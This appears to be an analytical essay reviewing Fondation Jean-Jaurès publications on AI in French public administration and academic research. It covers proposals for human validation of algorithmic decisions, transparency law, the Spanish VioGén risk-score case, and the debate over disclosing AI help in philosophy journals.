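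Supporters of commons disagree about how close they are to succeeding. Cyrielle Chatelain, the member of parliament who led the Assemblée nationale's inquiry into digital dependence, writes in *Les conclusions de 6 mois d'enquête sur nos vulnérabilités numériques* that effective, free and sovereign alternatives already exist but courage is missing. CIANum finds that open tools are still little used, and blames unclear governance, unsuitable funding and mistrust from past failures. The council's explanation is more convincing, because a ministry that adopts free software still needs someone to fix it when it breaks. If the ministry with the benefit appeals published its code, another agency could reuse the tool next year without paying to develop it again, but both would still have to rent the machines it runs on.

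## How does it want public services and universities to use AI?

The foundation's publications recommend that public officials use AI as an assistant and keep making the decisions themselves. For research, Étienne Cazin's note recommends disclosing AI's role in the work but not crediting it as an author. In both settings, it is hard to know whether the person who signs a decision or paper has done the thinking behind it.

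### Who wrote the report on public services

The foundation published *Le service public à l’épreuve de l’intelligence artificielle* in July 2025 through its own imprint, Éditions Fondation Jean-Jaurès, whereas it was a partner for Bria's brief. The fifteen proposals in *Le service public* are still those of its two coordinators, Émilie Agnoux and Johan Theuret, who signed them and warn that the other contributors may not share them. Agnoux and Theuret both helped to found the think tank Le Sens du service public, and Theuret is a senior manager at the city of Rennes.

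The report collects eight essays and two interviews from twelve contributors, including a hospital director, a sociologist of work, the Socialist senator Corinne Narassiguin and two officials from the Défenseur des droits, the authority that protects people in their dealings with public bodies. It has no survey or experiment of its own. Many of the figures on local government come from the Observatoire Data Publica, whose co-founder Jacques Priol is one of the contributors. Priol also runs a consultancy, Civiteo, which gives him a commercial interest in the subject, but he complains that suppliers sell AI that works and is of no use to anyone.

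The contributors disagree a good deal. Gilles Babinet, an entrepreneur who sat on the government's AI commission, thinks the state will have no choice but to adopt AI, and that AI could adapt lessons to each pupil. The novelist Diana Filippova thinks AI cannot create even the simplest lesson, and would like politicians to consider banning smartphones for children until lycée.

### What administrations do with AI, and what can go wrong

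Much of public services' use of AI is routine. Schools use it to predict how many children will eat in the canteen, towns to adjust the watering of parks, and courts to remove names from their judgments. Suppliers also offer algorithms that sort applications for social housing or nursery places, where a mistake would be much more serious.

By 2025, more than half of local authorities with over 3,500 inhabitants had begun to use AI, but most projects were still trials. Of the 250 projects that Priol's observatory studied between September 2023 and December 2024, only 21 had gone into regular service.

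A year after the report, the state inspectorates for finance, social affairs and the interior (IGF, IGAS and IGA, 2026) found that experience had already confirmed that AI saved time and improved quality and working conditions. They also found that IT departments mostly steer AI without consistent backing from senior management, which supports the coordinators' call for clear leadership.

The sociologist Yann Ferguson is more worried about staff. LaborIA, the research programme he directs, found that employers often leave workers out when they design a system. The software may then take over satisfying tasks and leave people to prepare its data and check its results. Officials who pick their own tools seem happier. The inspectorates cite a 2025 study in which 40% of local authority staff used AI secretly, and IGAS's *The roll-out of artificial intelligence in public administrations* treats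 this "shadow AI" as a sign that staff want the technology, but also as a risk to security and data protection.

The main risk for users is losing contact with a person, who is already hard to reach. In the report, Marius Bertolucci, a lecturer in public management, cites a study that found that 54% of calls to the family benefit offices (CAF) and 72% of calls to the health insurance service go unanswered. In 2024, a couple who could not get through to the CAF by phone wrote instead. The reply stated that it was 88% "facilitated" by AI and that an official had validated it, but the couple had no way of knowing what the official had checked.

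Software can also treat people very differently without making any error. Parcoursup, the national platform for university admissions, gives institutions an algorithm for ranking applicants, but Sciences Po Bordeaux built its own. In 2023, 3% of applicants from a scheme for disadvantaged pupils were admissible under Parcoursup's algorithm, compared with 19% under the Bordeaux one. Soizic Pénicaud, who studies public algorithms, uses the case to show that an algorithm's settings are political choices, which people can debate only if they know about them. Of the 72 systems her observatory had listed in national bodies, only 4% had a published evaluation.

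### The fifteen proposals

Agnoux and Theuret want AI to free officials for more useful work, and reject budget savings and staff cuts as reasons to adopt it. Some of their proposals repeat existing law, and others would need a lot of money.

| Proposal | What exists, and what is missing |
|---|---|
| Make every administration publish an AI strategy with ethical rules | Needs a new obligation |
| Name people and bodies to lead on AI | Administrations can do this now; a new agency would need money |
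| Fund public-interest AI research and university chairs | Needs money |
| Make AI usable by older people, disabled people and those uneasy with digital tools | Accessibility law covers public websites; the rest needs design work |
| Train officials and elected representatives before they use AI | The AI Act had a training duty when the report came out; a national plan needs money |
| Have a competent person validate each individual decision in advance | Needs a new rule and staff time |
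| Publish algorithms, explain decisions and order independent audits | Law since 2016, except for the audits |
| Prefer small models that use little energy | Buyers can do this now |
| Build open French or European models | Needs money |
| Control how others use public data, including commercially | Data protection law covers personal data; the rest needs new rules |
| Study social, ethical and environmental effects before any deployment | The law requires some studies of privacy and, from December 2027, of fundamental rights |
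| Set up permanent ways for citizens to take part | Needs money and organisation |
| Create an independent public observatory | Needs a new body with a budget |
| Put social and environmental clauses in AI contracts | Buyers can do this now; an obligation needs a new rule |
| Identify and protect human skills that automation threatens | Needs staff planning and training |

Transparency has the best legal basis, but compliance has been poor. Since 2016, French administrations that use algorithms to make decisions have had to tell the people concerned, explain the criteria and publish an inventory. Pénicaud names only three local bodies that have published one: Antibes, Paris and the department of Ille-et-Vilaine. The law also exempts algorithms used to fight fraud. The national family benefits fund relied on this exemption when it refused to publish the settings of a system that scores 13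 million households. Another law would change little unless someone checked that administrations complied.

A public observatory could do some of that checking. The Netherlands has a national register of nearly a thousand algorithms, which its regulators use to spot risky ones. The closest equivalent in France is Pénicaud's association, and she told the Assemblée nationale that volunteers run it without funding.

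### A risk score and the officer who can overrule it

The proposal for human validation would affect decisions most directly, and a Spanish case in Bertolucci's essay is a good test of it. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate how much danger a victim of domestic violence is in. An officer goes through about thirty standard questions, the software calculates a risk level, and the officer can change it.

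In 2018 a woman went to the police because her ex-husband had threatened to kill her and her two daughters. She had a recording. The officer, using VioGén, rated the risk as low, and a judge relied on that rating. The father later killed both girls.

The coordinators propose that a competent person validate any individual decision based on an algorithm before it takes effect. Here, an officer trained in domestic violence would have to listen to the recording before settling the level of risk. Bertolucci would also have teams that include researchers, unions and user groups audit the system before and after the police introduce it. He would limit AI to secondary tasks, which would probably rule out this kind of risk score.

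But VioGén already had a human check, and the officer who could have overruled the software didn't. Bertolucci writes that Spanish police "blindly" follow its recommendation in 95% of cases. That figure alone doesn't prove they follow it blindly, since officers would also usually agree with a very good tool. But this officer had strong evidence that the rating was too low.

Daniel Agacinski and Gabrielle du Boucher, the two contributors from the Défenseur des droits, explain why human checks on AI decisions fail. People tend to trust a machine's answer, and it is easier to be wrong after following the machine than after overruling it. The volume of decisions also makes checking harder, because administrations buy these systems to decide faster or with fewer staff. If a benefits office made 400 decisions a day with AI, checking each file for ten minutes would take about 67 hours, or nearly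 ten officials working seven-hour days. At one minute per file, a single official could check them all but could hardly read anything.

This is the strongest objection to the report's main safeguard, and it appears in the report itself. Bertolucci's other evidence is more mixed. He cites an experiment in which consultants did 23% worse with ChatGPT's help, but the researchers had deliberately chosen a task the model was bad at, and the consultants did better with it on other tasks. The Australian Robodebt scandal, which affected about 500,000 people, involved crudely averaging incomes and no machine learning, so it is good evidence against automation without proper checks but weak evidence about AI.

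The coordinators would make supervision "effective" through training and competent staff. Agacinski and du Boucher's solution is better: a right to an explanation of every individual decision that an algorithm helped make. An official who has only clicked "approve" will struggle to give reasons, and the person affected can challenge bad ones. This right would also take staff time, but users could test whether it was working.

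The foundation would go beyond current French law in some respects. Since 2018, an administration has been able to fully automate an individual decision if it controls the algorithm, uses no sensitive data, informs the person and provides human intervention on appeal. The Constitutional Council does not allow such a decision to be based solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules. This ban does not apply if a human checks the decision, so an administration could get round it with a purely symbolic check. Agacinski and du Boucher doubt that self-learning systems can ever fully meet the transparency requirement. If they are right, an office that decides on benefits should often choose simpler software with fixed rules.

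### Cazin on research

Universities have the same problem with signatures, but academic careers also depend on them. Cazin's note for the Fondation Jean-Jaurès describes how academics have gone from using large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to correct commas and summarise papers they haven't read to using them to suggest connections between sources and draft whole parts of articles. Backman's introduction contrasts academics who hide their use of AI with the poet Henri Michaux, who acknowledged writing under the influence of mescaline.

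Backman cites the growing number of journal articles as one proof, but this is weak evidence because the number was rising long before chatbots. The philosopher Maximilian Noichl has better evidence from running published papers through detection software. He estimates in Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026) that 12% of philosophy published in 2026 involved some AI assistance, though the figure varies with the detector. Generative AI use is much higher among students, at close to 90% in 2025 according to Aussel, a researcher in Marseille.

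Cazin's main example is Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong. In July 2026 the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* published an article under Goldstein's name that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had largely written. Goldstein supplied the thesis, gave several hundred comments and made the main decisions about composition, while Claude also developed part of the argument. Goldstein compared himself to "a heavy-handed supervisor" writing with a PhD student. The example is awkward for Filippova's claim, made a year earlier, that AI cannot create an idea.

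The journal's editors knew how Goldstein had worked, and Linacre (2026) reports in *Philosophically speaking* that they published the article to provoke a debate. Goldstein acknowledged Claude and described the process in detail. The editor explained that Claude was not a co-author because the publisher, Wiley, does not allow it, according to Svensson (2026) in *Borde filosofer använda mer AI?*.

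Cazin thinks the old categories no longer fit such a text, which he sees as a mixture of human impulses, books by generations of dead authors, automatic calculations and editorial choices. He describes the model as "ni auteur ni domestique invisible" (neither an author nor an invisible servant). In practice, this suggests that a human author should take responsibility for the text and disclose what the machine did. Cazin expects Goldstein's way of working to become routine.

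Within weeks, however, the journal banned AI-authored content, as Daily Nous reported in *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content*. The journal argues in its new policy that there are many ways to share knowledge but few to identify talented researchers. This is the best objection to relying on disclosure, because a hiring committee needs to know whether a candidate can produce a good argument, though a reader may not care who wrote it. Goldstein's account, which Cazin mentions, partly meets the objection because it shows a committee which ideas were his. But such accounts work only if authors are honest, and editors have little time to read them when AI-generated submissions have flooded some journals, as Weinberg (2026) notes in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research*.

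The *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* objects for a different reason. Its policy, BJPS (2026), describes philosophy as "conducted by persons, for persons" and as aiming at understanding, not only at producing truths. Disclosure doesn't answer this objection, because an author can disclose using AI and still barely understand the argument. The policy also forbids referees to use AI for their reports.

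The law offers little help here. The AI Act requires a label on some AI-generated text that informs the public, but not when a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it, as a journal normally does. Data protection law applies if a researcher pastes interviews with named people into a chatbot. Beyond these laws, disclosure depends on journals, publishers and universities, which can write rules without waiting for parliament but would have to train people to follow them.

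Backman's question about researchers' freedom is harder to settle with a rule, because habit, not any requirement, would push French academics toward American models. A specialist in Senegalese politics who asks a model for the main works on a subject may get a list of mostly American political science that omits a thesis written in French in Dakar. The specialist would notice the omission, but if thousands of less expert readers accept the same list, the thesis loses its audience.

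The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has a related worry about prose. In Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026), he asks how far readers should let themselves absorb a writer's habits of thought and hidden presuppositions. Backman does not measure this effect, and it may be small.

A French supplier would not necessarily solve the problem. Priol points out that a town may have less control over a French model trained on unknown data than over an American one trained on open data. The same is true of a university. Researchers would need to know which books and journals went into the model, and somebody would have to pay to add those in French, Arabic or Wolof.
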